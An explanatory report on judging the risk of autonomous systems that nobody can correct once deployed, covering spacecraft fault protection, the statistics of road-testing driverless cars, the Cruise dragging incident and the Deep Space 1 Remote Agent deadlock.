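# Machine assessment of autonomous system risk when humans cannot intervene after deployment

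## What it means that nobody can step in

An autonomous system is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it, without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless cars, spacecraft, underwater survey vehicles, some weapons and some computer programs. Most autonomous systems work where someone can step in. A factory robot has a stop button, for example, and an airliner has pilots. The rest work where no person can correct a mistake before it causes damage.

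When nobody can step in after deployment, people have to judge a system's danger beforehand, often with the help of other machines that run simulations or search for faults. After deployment, only equipment on the spot can judge it. An *assessor* is a machine that judges how risky a system is, and the *assessed system* is the system it judges. The assessor may be part of that system or separate from it. The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can recall or correct the system.

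Spacecraft engineers have faced this problem for decades, but nobody has a general solution. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about thirty specialists. It describes assurance, the work of giving good grounds for trusting autonomous systems, as an unresolved problem.

### How intervention fails

The simplest obstacle to intervention is distance. Even at the speed of light, a radio command takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, according to NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*. A question and its answer take twice that. When the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, Mars was about 205 million kilometres away, according to Space.com's *What time will NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars today?*, so a signal needed a little over eleven minutes. The descent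 lasts about seven minutes, so by the time engineers received the first sign of trouble, the rover would already have landed or crashed. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that controllers therefore track both when something happens at the spacecraft and when Earth learns of it.

The link can also fail outright. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and its charged particles garble the radio signal. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated that every crewed mission they studied would have one such disruption, lasting two to three weeks. A planet can also block the line of sight. Before Perseverance landed, NASA JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers* warned that the rover would be beyond the Martian horizon as seen from Earth for most of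 the last two minutes of its descent, which ruled out direct contact. On Earth, seawater absorbs radio waves, and a vehicle beneath an ice sheet cannot surface to raise an antenna. An enemy can jam a control signal with noise. Sometimes the problem that makes help necessary also breaks the link. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, made this point about vehicles that rely on a remote security centre, since a cyberattack may cut the connection the centre would have used to respond.

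Even with a perfect communications link, a person cannot intervene if the event is over before they have understood it. In a draft *Fault Management Handbook*, NASA (2012) told designers to ask how quickly the system must respond to each fault, and gave a tenth of a second, one second and one orbit as sample values. One orbit leaves time for people to discuss the fault, but a tenth of a second is too short for a person to do anything useful, even with a hand on the switch.

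Some acts are irreversible. A solid-fuel rocket motor, once lit, burns until its fuel is gone, and someone who publishes software cannot recall every copy. In *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, Hayden and Tumer (2005) separated "hard" critical events, whose failure has irreversible consequences, from "soft" ones, where a workaround may still save the mission after a failure. The go/no-go check just before a hard event is the last chance to decide against it. They reviewed several lost or damaged NASA missions to see what might have changed a "go" to a "no-go", and found that in many cases the craft had no sensor that could have shown the problem.

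These obstacles often come together. A landing on Mars is too far away, too fast and impossible to repeat.

### Late help and no help

In many cases help does come, but late. Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly the problem grows. A response has to be faster than what NASA calls the *time to criticality*, which is the time a failure's effects take to spread until they permanently compromise one of the mission's objectives.

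NASA's handbook breaks the response to a fault into stages. The fault's effects must become observable, something must detect them, a person or system must diagnose the failure and choose an action, and the action must finish. If that person is on the ground, the data must also reach them and their commands must travel back. The spacecraft may store its readings for hours or days until its next scheduled contact, so the 22 minutes of signal travel can be one of the smaller parts of the total delay.

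This allows software and operators to divide the work. In one of the handbook's examples, on-board software cuts the power to a failing unit at once, and operators on Earth restore the function later. The software must act before the failure does permanent harm, and the operators must act before the mission loses too much from being without the unit. An assessor in this position only has to recognise early enough that something is wrong and put the craft into a condition that will last until somebody can investigate the cause.

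Designers can also extend the time before a fault becomes critical. Badger (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, studied a ship that would stay empty in Mars orbit while its crew worked on the surface. The ship would have to operate without ground control for two to three weeks while the Sun blocked communication. For keeping the ship's electronics in their normal state, Badger put the current time to criticality at minutes and the required time at months. One way to extend this time is *safing*, which means reducing or switching off a faulty part to protect the vital ones.

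Badger measures the available time from the first sign of a problem, while the handbook measures it from the failure itself. These starting points are nearly the same when a failure is detected immediately, but otherwise much of the available time may have passed before any instrument registers a change.

When outside help is unavailable rather than delayed, any judgement made on board is final, and nobody will correct a wrong diagnosis while it still matters. Even on a crewed spacecraft, the crew may not always be able to step in. NASA requires these spacecraft to perform the functions that keep the crew alive without support from Earth, and the guidance in its *HR-39* extends this requirement to times when the crew is absent or incapacitated.

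### Risk, and two ways of misjudging it

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tripping on a kerb is likely and usually costs a bruise; falling from a roof is unlikely and may be fatal. The usual calculation multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p stands for the probability of a harm and s for its severity. The formula is convenient for comparing designs, but it treats one chance in a million of killing a thousand people as equal to one chance in a thousand of killing one person, and many people would not accept that trade.

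The probabilities have no meaning without the *operating conditions*, the situations a system will meet in use and how often it will meet each. Suppose a car fails to stop in time once in 100 emergency brakings on ice and once in 100,000 on a dry road (the numbers are invented). If one in ten of a driver's emergency brakings is on ice, the overall failure rate is about one in 1,000. If only one in 1,000 is on ice, the rate is about one in 50,000. The risk differs fifty-fold for the same car, so a tester who misjudges how often drivers will brake on ice can badly misjudge the risk.

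Severity also depends on the situation. Hamad and Steinhorst gave the example of an attacker who corrupts a car's satellite navigation, which poses a small risk while the car is parked and a much larger one on a motorway. They complained that security risk assessment mostly takes place during design, often ignores such differences, and cannot account for attacks unknown at the time.

A *fallback* is an action or mode that a system switches to when it rates the risk of continuing as too high. For example, in a power cut, some lifts travel on battery power to the nearest floor and open their doors.

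An assessor can make two kinds of error. A *missed hazard* is a real danger that it fails to report, as when a smoke alarm stays silent while a sofa smoulders. A *false alarm* is a report of a danger that doesn't exist, as when the alarm goes off over burnt toast. Making the alarm more sensitive generally reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. A false alarm hardly matters in a kitchen, where somebody can see that it's only toast. When nobody can overrule the alarm, the fallback goes ahead, and a false alarm can do as much damage as a fault. According to NASA's handbook, most missions trigger a fault monitor by accident at least once.

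Hayden and Tumer describe a harmful false alarm on NEAR, a spacecraft on its way to orbit the asteroid Eros. The normal jolt of its engine starting up exceeded a safety limit on sideways acceleration, which engineers had set too low for that design, so the protective software aborted the burn. The script for an abort lacked a command, and the spacecraft began to tumble and fired its thrusters thousands of times, wasting fuel. The engine had been working properly, so all the harm came from the false alarm and the abort response.

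### Three tasks for machines

Machines can check a system before release, but the check is only as good as its resemblance to the conditions the system will face afterwards. A program may run the system through many simulated missions, or prove mathematically that its code meets a stated requirement. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements covering matters such as collisions, the point of contact and the force of the grip. They checked the system by proof, in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

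A machine can judge its own state while in use. The workshop report includes the example of a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work. If the radio signal drops out, the drone has to retrace its path and land without hitting the walls or starting a fire. The usual tool for this is a *runtime monitor*, an assessor that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers an action. In the debris project, runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected on purpose. This evidence is useful but limited, because researchers can only inject faults they have thought of.

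A machine can also judge another system, sometimes one that a different company built for a different purpose. For example, several driverless cars approaching a junction may exchange reports on what each has detected. Hamad and Steinhorst argue that each car should check whether the reports are plausible and treat them as potentially malicious until it has proof otherwise, because another vehicle might send a false report to get through first. Encryption does not solve this, because a secure channel can confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the message is true.

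### Stopping safely

The commonest fallback is to stop and wait for help. Whether it works depends on what happens to the machine after it has stopped.

A satellite in a stable orbit needs no engine to stay up, so it can wait for a while in a safe state. NASA's *Initialization*, a collection of design rules for flight software, defines a spacecraft's safe state as one in which its temperature and orientation are stable, it has surplus electrical power, and it can receive commands and transmit a signal. The rules give 14 days as the typical time this state should last, but each project can set its own. A Mars mission would sometimes need longer. McBrayer and colleagues calculated a 16-day disruption for 2045.

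A lander halfway through its descent has no such state. It falls if it shuts down its engine, runs out of fuel if it hovers, and cannot climb back to orbit. Finishing the landing is usually the safest option, even with something broken. The same NASA rules therefore require the protective software to restore whatever functions the craft needs and complete the event on time when the event must succeed without help from the ground. Engineers call this approach *fail-operational*, in contrast to the satellite's *fail-safe* approach.

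Many systems fall between the two. The mine drone can stop in mid-air, but hovering drains its battery. A probe flying past a comet would survive a shutdown but lose the few hours of observation it was sent to make, so whether stopping is safe depends on which harm one is trying to avoid. The answer can also change during a single mission. A Mars rover can wait for instructions while it cruises through space and once it is on the surface, but not during the minutes it takes to land.

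A satellite's fallback can also fail. NASA lost its Lewis spacecraft, and the investigation board traced the loss directly to a technically flawed safe mode. The operations team had relied on that mode without proof that it worked, and had not monitored the spacecraft adequately in the first phase of the mission. A fallback needs as much testing as the system it protects, arguably more, because it runs when something has already gone wrong.

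Anyone judging a machine that nobody can intervene in after release has to ask what people knew about it beforehand, which tests that knowledge came from, and how closely the tests matched the operating conditions. They also have to ask what the machine could observe after release, because no assessor can act on a danger that the machine's sensors do not detect. Finally, they need to ask what reason there is to believe an assessor that reports that all is well or that it is time to abort.

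## How many test miles would show that a driverless car is safe

The most direct way to test whether a driverless car is safe is to drive it in real traffic and count the accidents. Developers do this, almost always with a trained person at the wheel who can take over. But deaths are rare even when people drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American rates as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car three times as deadly as the average human driver would have about an even chance of covering 20 million miles without killing anyone.

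### The rule for a test without failures

Suppose a car has the same probability, R, of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The probability that it drives one mile without causing a death is 1 − R. For n miles, the probability is (1 − R)ⁿ, which for small R is almost exactly e^(−Rn).

Now let R be the highest death rate that a regulator would accept. A car at that limit should have little chance of passing the test, and the usual choice is 5%. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

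n = −ln(0.05) / R ≈ 3 / R

Statisticians say that a car that covers this distance without a death has shown a rate below R "with 95% confidence". This means that a car too dangerous to accept would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a car is safe after it passes also depends on how likely it was to be safe beforehand, which the rule doesn't take into account.

With the human death rate as the limit, R is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the same reasoning would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing an injury rate below the human one takes only about 3.9 million miles without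 an injury.

This shows only that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure the rate itself to within 20%, again with 95% confidence. If the car were as dangerous as a human driver, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer car would take even longer to test, because deaths would be rarer.

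Systems such as airbags and reactor emergency shutdowns act only when called on, so the natural unit for testing them is the demand (one such call) rather than the mile. To show at 95% confidence that such a system works at least 999 times in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05. (Rocket destruct systems have to meet a target of this kind.) *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* rounds the number to 3,000 and gives 4,600 for 99% confidence. Each tenfold cut in the permitted failure probability requires ten times as many trials.

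Small tests can therefore seem like much stronger evidence than they are. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares a landing program that succeeds in 10 out of 10 simulated landings with one that succeeds in 200 out of 200. By the rule above, the first record supports a success rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence, and the second supports at least 98.5%.

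### What aviation had already found

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to certify a driverless car. The most critical systems on an airliner are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure from just one critical system, and an airliner has many.

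In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

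Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Programmers who fix each fault as it appears can plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line to predict when the program will be good enough. In one experiment, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a flight program that handles ten inputs a second, the target was about 3 in a million billion per input. Butler and Finelli extended the line and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

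Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could finish in 16 days if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Flight software takes in ten or more inputs a second, usually with little computing power to spare, so testers can't speed it up much. A car's software also reads its sensors many times a second.

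Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other end. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for another t hours? They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and revises it in the light of the test. A program with failure rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean test shifts belief towards low values of λ. If the observer starts by treating all values of λ as equally likely, averaging over the revised beliefs gives

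probability of no failure for another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support only even odds of another thousand without one, and odds of ten to one against another ten thousand.

This result depends on the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admitted was rather unrealistic. It gives a failure rate between 100 and 101 per hour the same weight as one between 0 and 1, with no upper limit, so nearly all its weight is on terrible programs. They used it because a more common prior for representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when the test has produced no failures. It also agrees with the ordinary rule that t₀ failure-free hours give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀. So the 275 million miles that would show a death rate below the human one would,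 on the same assumptions, give only an even chance of another 275 million miles without a death.

A more optimistic prior gives a better result, but most of that result then comes from the prior rather than the test. In another of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million. An observer who believes after the test that the program meets this requirement must have started with nearly the same belief. With one of the priors they tried, the probability was already 46% before the test, and the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

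### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

By the time a car goes on the road, its makers have analysed the design, tested the parts and perhaps built similar cars. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) objected that calculations based only on miles ignore this knowledge. One of the co-authors, Strigini, had spent decades warning about inflated claims.

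Their method was a variant of *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian statistics needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers can rarely defend one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the alternative, in which engineers state only the few beliefs they can justify. Of the many priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test.

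An example with invented beliefs shows how much this can save. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, before any road testing, that their car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate, H. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at a tenth of H. It puts the other 10% just above H, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind of bad car to expose. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

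9 × e^(0.9Hn) to 1

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. That takes about 76 million miles, which the 100 cars could drive in three and a half years. The rule that ignores prior knowledge requires 275 million miles. If the engineers were only 50% sure to begin with, they would need about 300 million miles, slightly more than under that rule.

The saving therefore depends on how the engineers justify their 90%. One possible justification is a record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has produced n systems and all of them succeeded, someone with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% this way takes eight earlier systems, all comparable with the new one and all known to have met the target. Few companies have built eight comparable driverless cars, and confirming that each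 one met the target would have taken a great many miles.

Opinions on the method's practical value are fairly similar. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) found that high initial confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concluded that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads, though in theory it lets testers combine different kinds of evidence. One of the researchers who developed the conservative approach for cars conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

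The method is perhaps more useful for deciding how quickly to expand a fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company puts a few cars on the road and adds more as safe miles accumulate. This can work because, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of driving another t₀ miles without failure after t₀ failure-free miles is one half, but the chance of driving another tenth of t₀ without failure is about 91%. Each small step is therefore fairly likely to be free of failures, and the miles it adds are evidence for taking the next one. The scheme also needs somebody who can halt the expansion when an accident happens.

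### Simulated miles and chosen scenarios

Computers can simulate far more miles than cars can drive. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, though many people who cited them had assumed they had. But other doubts matter more as the miles increase. The testers have to trust the *test harness*, the software that feeds situations to the system, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether the system responded correctly. The oracle, like any assessor, can miss a hazard. If the programmers left black ice out of the simulator, another billion simulated miles will not show how the car handles it.

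Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so testers try to concentrate on the dangerous moments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with two parts. One resembles a driving test, with set exercises such as following another car or reacting when one cuts in. The other places the car in simulated traffic modelled on recordings of real drivers, but the simulated drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do.

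The second part corrects the final crash rate with a technique called *importance sampling*. Suppose that drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the simulator makes them do it once in ten. Dangerous cut-ins are then 1,000 times too common, so each crash they cause counts as a thousandth of a crash. The testers see plenty of crashes and still get an unbiased rate, provided that one in 10,000 is the right frequency. If the real frequency is one in 1,000, the estimate for this kind of crash will be ten times too low.

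In *scenario-based testing*, which the industry favours, testers choose situations that they expect to be difficult and run the car through them in a simulator, on a closed track or on the road. The method is good at exposing the faults that its designers thought to look for. It shows overall risk less clearly, a weakness that *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) criticised. Nobody can test the endless combinations of speed, weather, road layout and traffic, and there is no agreed rule for when to stop. Even a car that passes every chosen scenario has an unknown probability of crashing in the next situation it meets.

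Their remedy is to weight each scenario by how often it occurs. The probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen scenario is the sum of the frequencies of all the scenarios in which it fails. Testers have to supply these frequencies when they use a list of hard cases, but not when they test on ordinary roads, where the car encounters scenarios at their natural frequencies.

How much a repair improves safety also depends on how often the fault causes a failure. A study of large IBM programs in the 1980s found that many faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues (2025) put it above 60%. With either figure, a team could fix many faults and barely make the car safer, while missing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. In Zhao and colleagues' models,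 each method does better under some conditions, so road miles are not always the better choice.

Liu and colleagues object to the focus on hard cases for a different reason. They cite a finding that more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that finding is right, a library of extreme situations would miss many of the situations that lead to crashes.

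Companies combine these methods. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one specialist from each of nine companies in six countries. The companies used simulation to run many tests and to cover situations too dangerous to stage. They used real hardware, test tracks and public roads to test what a simulator leaves out, such as communication delays between components. They followed no standard sequence. The specialists doubted whether their scenarios were adequate, whether their simulators were realistic, and whether they could tell when they had tested enough. Nine interviews cannot represent the industry, and seven were with people the researchers already knew or had worked with, but the statisticians raise the same doubts.

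### Learning from cars already in service

A company that has put its cars on the road can count real crashes, and a large fleet collects miles quickly. But part of the safety test then takes place while the public is already exposed to the risk.

Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. A separate team compared this record with human driving and found that the cars might have fewer crashes that damaged only property, but could not draw a conclusion about injuries or deaths because the cars had driven too few miles. At the human rate, one would expect about one reported injury in 1.3 million miles and about one death in 70 times that distance.

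Fleets have since grown. According to Liu and colleagues, Waymo, which came out of Google's project, was carrying passengers in ten American cities by early 2026. As the miles accumulate, a company can draw conclusions first about crashes, then injuries, then deaths.

More miles do not make the comparison with human drivers fair. People often fail to report minor crashes, whereas a driverless car may record every scrape. After allowing for unreported cases, Kalra and Paddock raised the estimated human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A car that crashed 300 times over that distance would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. Comparing a taxi fleet on city streets with a national average that includes rural highways also mixes the effect of the roads with the effect of the driver.

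The car also changes as its makers update the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's records of people taking over from the car during tests. They tried to predict the trend with models that allow for faults being fixed, but the predictions varied with the model. An update can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only direct evidence about a new version comes from the miles driven with that version.

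### When the tests do not match the road

All these calculations assume that the tests match the operating conditions. If the 100 cars complete their 275 million miles in places where it never snows, the 95% confidence applies only to dry and rainy roads. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver on snow could pass that test perfectly. In a country where 2% of driving is on snow, it would then kill at least twice as often as human drivers do. (The numbers for snow are invented.)

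Bridge engineers deal with unfamiliar conditions by adding strength, since a bridge that holds twice the expected load will also hold anything lighter. Littlewood and Strigini explained that software has no such margin, because a program can handle two situations correctly and fail on one that seems to lie between them. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Jiang and Yang make the same point about their landing programs, whose measured reliability holds only for the simulated winds, starting positions and sensor errors. Past frequencies are also a poor guide where an enemy can choose the situations, as in war.

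*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how to use earlier test evidence when conditions change, such as when a car stays in one city while the seasons change. Counting summer miles in full towards a claim about winter may lead to overconfidence, but ignoring them wastes evidence and means starting the expensive testing again. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine the earlier evidence with new miles, which reduces the number of new miles needed but still requires someone to judge how relevant the summer miles are to winter.

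In San Francisco in October 2023, an unusual combination of events led a driverless taxi to drag a pedestrian along the road. A car with a human driver had struck her and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. The taxi then moved off again with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Liu and colleagues. She survived with serious injuries.

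Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is a terrible choice when someone is under the car. This car would have passed tests of whether its software noticed a collision and whether it could pull over safely. To expose the fault, testers needed a scenario in which a person ended up beneath the car and the software misjudged where the impact had come from. The fault was also a failure of risk assessment, because the software had to judge which action was less risky and no driver was on board to correct it.

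After a collision like this one, a company can take its fleet off the road, study the recordings and change the software in every car. But the builders of a space probe may have only one craft, and if it fails at a critical moment there may be nothing left to repair. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record of successes gives the next attempt a one-half probability of success when there have been no earlier attempts, and two thirds after one success. Engineers who expect better than even odds for a first landing have to justify them from the design and from tests on Earth, which can only imitate the conditions at the destination.

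## The Deep Space 1 spacecraft and the fault that testing missed

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in space. One of them was Remote Agent, a program that could run a spacecraft with little help from Earth. It took control of the probe in May 1999 and got stuck within a day, because of a fault that had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. Two years earlier, a different kind of check had found the same mistake in another part of the program.

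Operators usually control a spacecraft by sending it a long list of timed commands. Remote Agent accepted goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the two goals for the flight: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's course from pictures of asteroids, and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

A *planner* turned these goals into a timetable. It used a model of the spacecraft containing rules such as "the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it", so a photograph could require time for a turn. When two tasks clashed, the planner went back and tried another arrangement. An *executive* then carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands and checking that they had worked. If a device went off during an hour when the plan required it to be on, the executive would try to switch it on again.

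The third part, Livingstone, was the assessor. It received a copy of every command and compared the expected result with the sensor readings. Its model listed the ways in which each component could work or fail. For example, a switch might be stuck, or it might be working while its sensor was broken. Livingstone looked for a combination of these conditions that agreed with all the readings, then recommended a repair or a workaround. It did not always need an exact diagnosis. When the readings showed only that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut, it could recommend a control mode that would work whichever valve was stuck.

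Remote Agent could command the ion engine, the camera, the navigation software, the probe's orientation and some power switches. The engineers originally planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 managers told them not to switch the camera off, because of the effect on its temperature, and to limit engine time to 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The engineers replaced the six-day trial with a two-day one. Either the ground or the probe's ordinary fault-protection software could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. This is much like runtime assurance, in which a simple program can take over from a complex one.

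### Tests on the ground

The engineers tested Remote Agent on several systems, from ordinary workstations to a copy of the probe's computer connected to spare flight hardware. Bernard and colleagues list the main ones:

| Test system | What stood in for the spacecraft | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | The team's own simulator | 35 times real time | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
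| Babybed | The team's own simulator | 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | The project's official simulators | Real time | 10 |
| Hotbench | Official simulators and spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Official simulators and spare flight hardware | Real time | 2 |

Counting repeats, the team ran more than 3,400 tests on the two simplest systems and 32 on the three most realistic. It could not run many more on the realistic systems because other teams needed them too, and ten tests on the Hotbench took four weeks.

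The tests found many faults. Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues count more than 800 bugs in six months and note that developers often fixed bugs without filing a report.

The tests missed some faults because they rested on wrong assumptions. The planner's testers assumed that the probe would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. They also chose test cases that covered every pair of values for the settings they varied, but one failure depended on three settings at once. Remote Agent might have to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day trial, which was too many to test. Late in the project, the team tried a better method, working out by hand the 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change and testing 88 cases at, near or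 between them. This exposed two more bugs.

From January 1999, a board had to approve every change to the program. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each repair altered a program that had already passed its tests, and there was less and less time to repeat those tests, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and avoid the situation that would trigger it.

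### Races and deadlocks

The executive ran many tasks at once. A single processor does this by switching rapidly between tasks, and the order in which their steps execute varies from run to run. In a *race condition*, the result depends on that order. In a *deadlock*, two tasks each wait for something that only the other can provide.

A race can cause a deadlock. Suppose process A checks for messages and, if it finds none, pauses until a bell rings. Process B sends A a message, rings the bell and pauses until A replies. This works if B sends the message before A checks, and also if B sends it after A has paused. But the steps can also fall in this order:

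1. A checks for messages and finds none.
2. B sends a message, rings the bell and pauses for the reply.
3. A pauses until the bell rings.

The bell has already rung, so A never wakes and B never gets its reply. Programmers can prevent this by putting A's check and pause in a *critical section*, a group of steps that no other process can interrupt.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding such faults. Two ten-step processes can interleave in 184,756 ways, and the tester does not control which one occurs. The dangerous gap between process A's check and its pause may last a tiny fraction of a second.

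### Checking every state

*Model checking* deals with this by exploring every state that a system can reach. A state records how far each process has got and what values are in memory. The two ten-step processes have 121 combinations of positions, far fewer than the number of possible orders, because many orders pass through the same states. From each state, the checker follows every possible next step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated requirement, it prints the steps that led there. If it never does, the requirement holds for every order.

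Values in memory multiply the number of states. Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory, which could in principle hold 2 to the power of about 268 million different patterns, so nobody could check the whole program this way. Engineers check a simplified model instead.

In April and May 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN to analyze part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks to build. Each SPIN run then took at most 20 seconds and typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

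The researchers chose the code that stopped tasks from interfering with each other. One task might need the camera on while another tried to switch it off, so each task had to use a table to lock the conditions it needed. A runtime monitor inside the executive woke whenever something changed and checked that the locked conditions still held. The researchers stated two requirements: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must stop.

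SPIN found five errors. One broke the first requirement and three broke the second, all because processes could interleave in ways the programmers had not expected. The fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors. In one of them, the monitor checked for new events, found none and was about to pause when a condition failed. The signal came too early to wake it, and the monitor missed the failure. The researchers recommended putting the check and the pause in a critical section.

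### The flight

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May 1999. An unrelated fault on the probe had used up a week of the schedule, so the managers had agreed to skip the easier 12-hour trial. Almost at once, the planner surprised the team by searching for a plan along a different path from the one it had followed on the ground. The plan was correct, and the team later found that the probe's list of target asteroids differed from the copy on Earth. Bernard and colleagues admitted that their own discomfort resembled critics' objections to autonomy.

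Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated fault in which false sensor readings indicated that the camera's power switch was stuck on. After trying several times to turn the camera off, the software made a new plan that left it running.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine on time. The probe was healthy, and parts of the program were still running. Remote Agent had been sending Earth a record of significant events and of the messages between its parts. From this record the team could tell that it had stopped carrying out the plan altogether, rather than abandoning the plan or skipping one command. The executive still accepted simple commands from the ground, which the team used to collect more data. At 4:10 p.m. a ground command halted the experiment, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999).

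By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two processes in the executive had deadlocked because a check and a pause were not inside a critical section, just as in the 1997 error.

People had to work out what had happened, although Remote Agent provided useful records. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, gave the software much of the credit for the diagnosis, saying in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that it provided all the clues. Livingstone's model covered switches, sensors, valves and other hardware but not the executive's own code, so Livingstone could not have identified a deadlock there.

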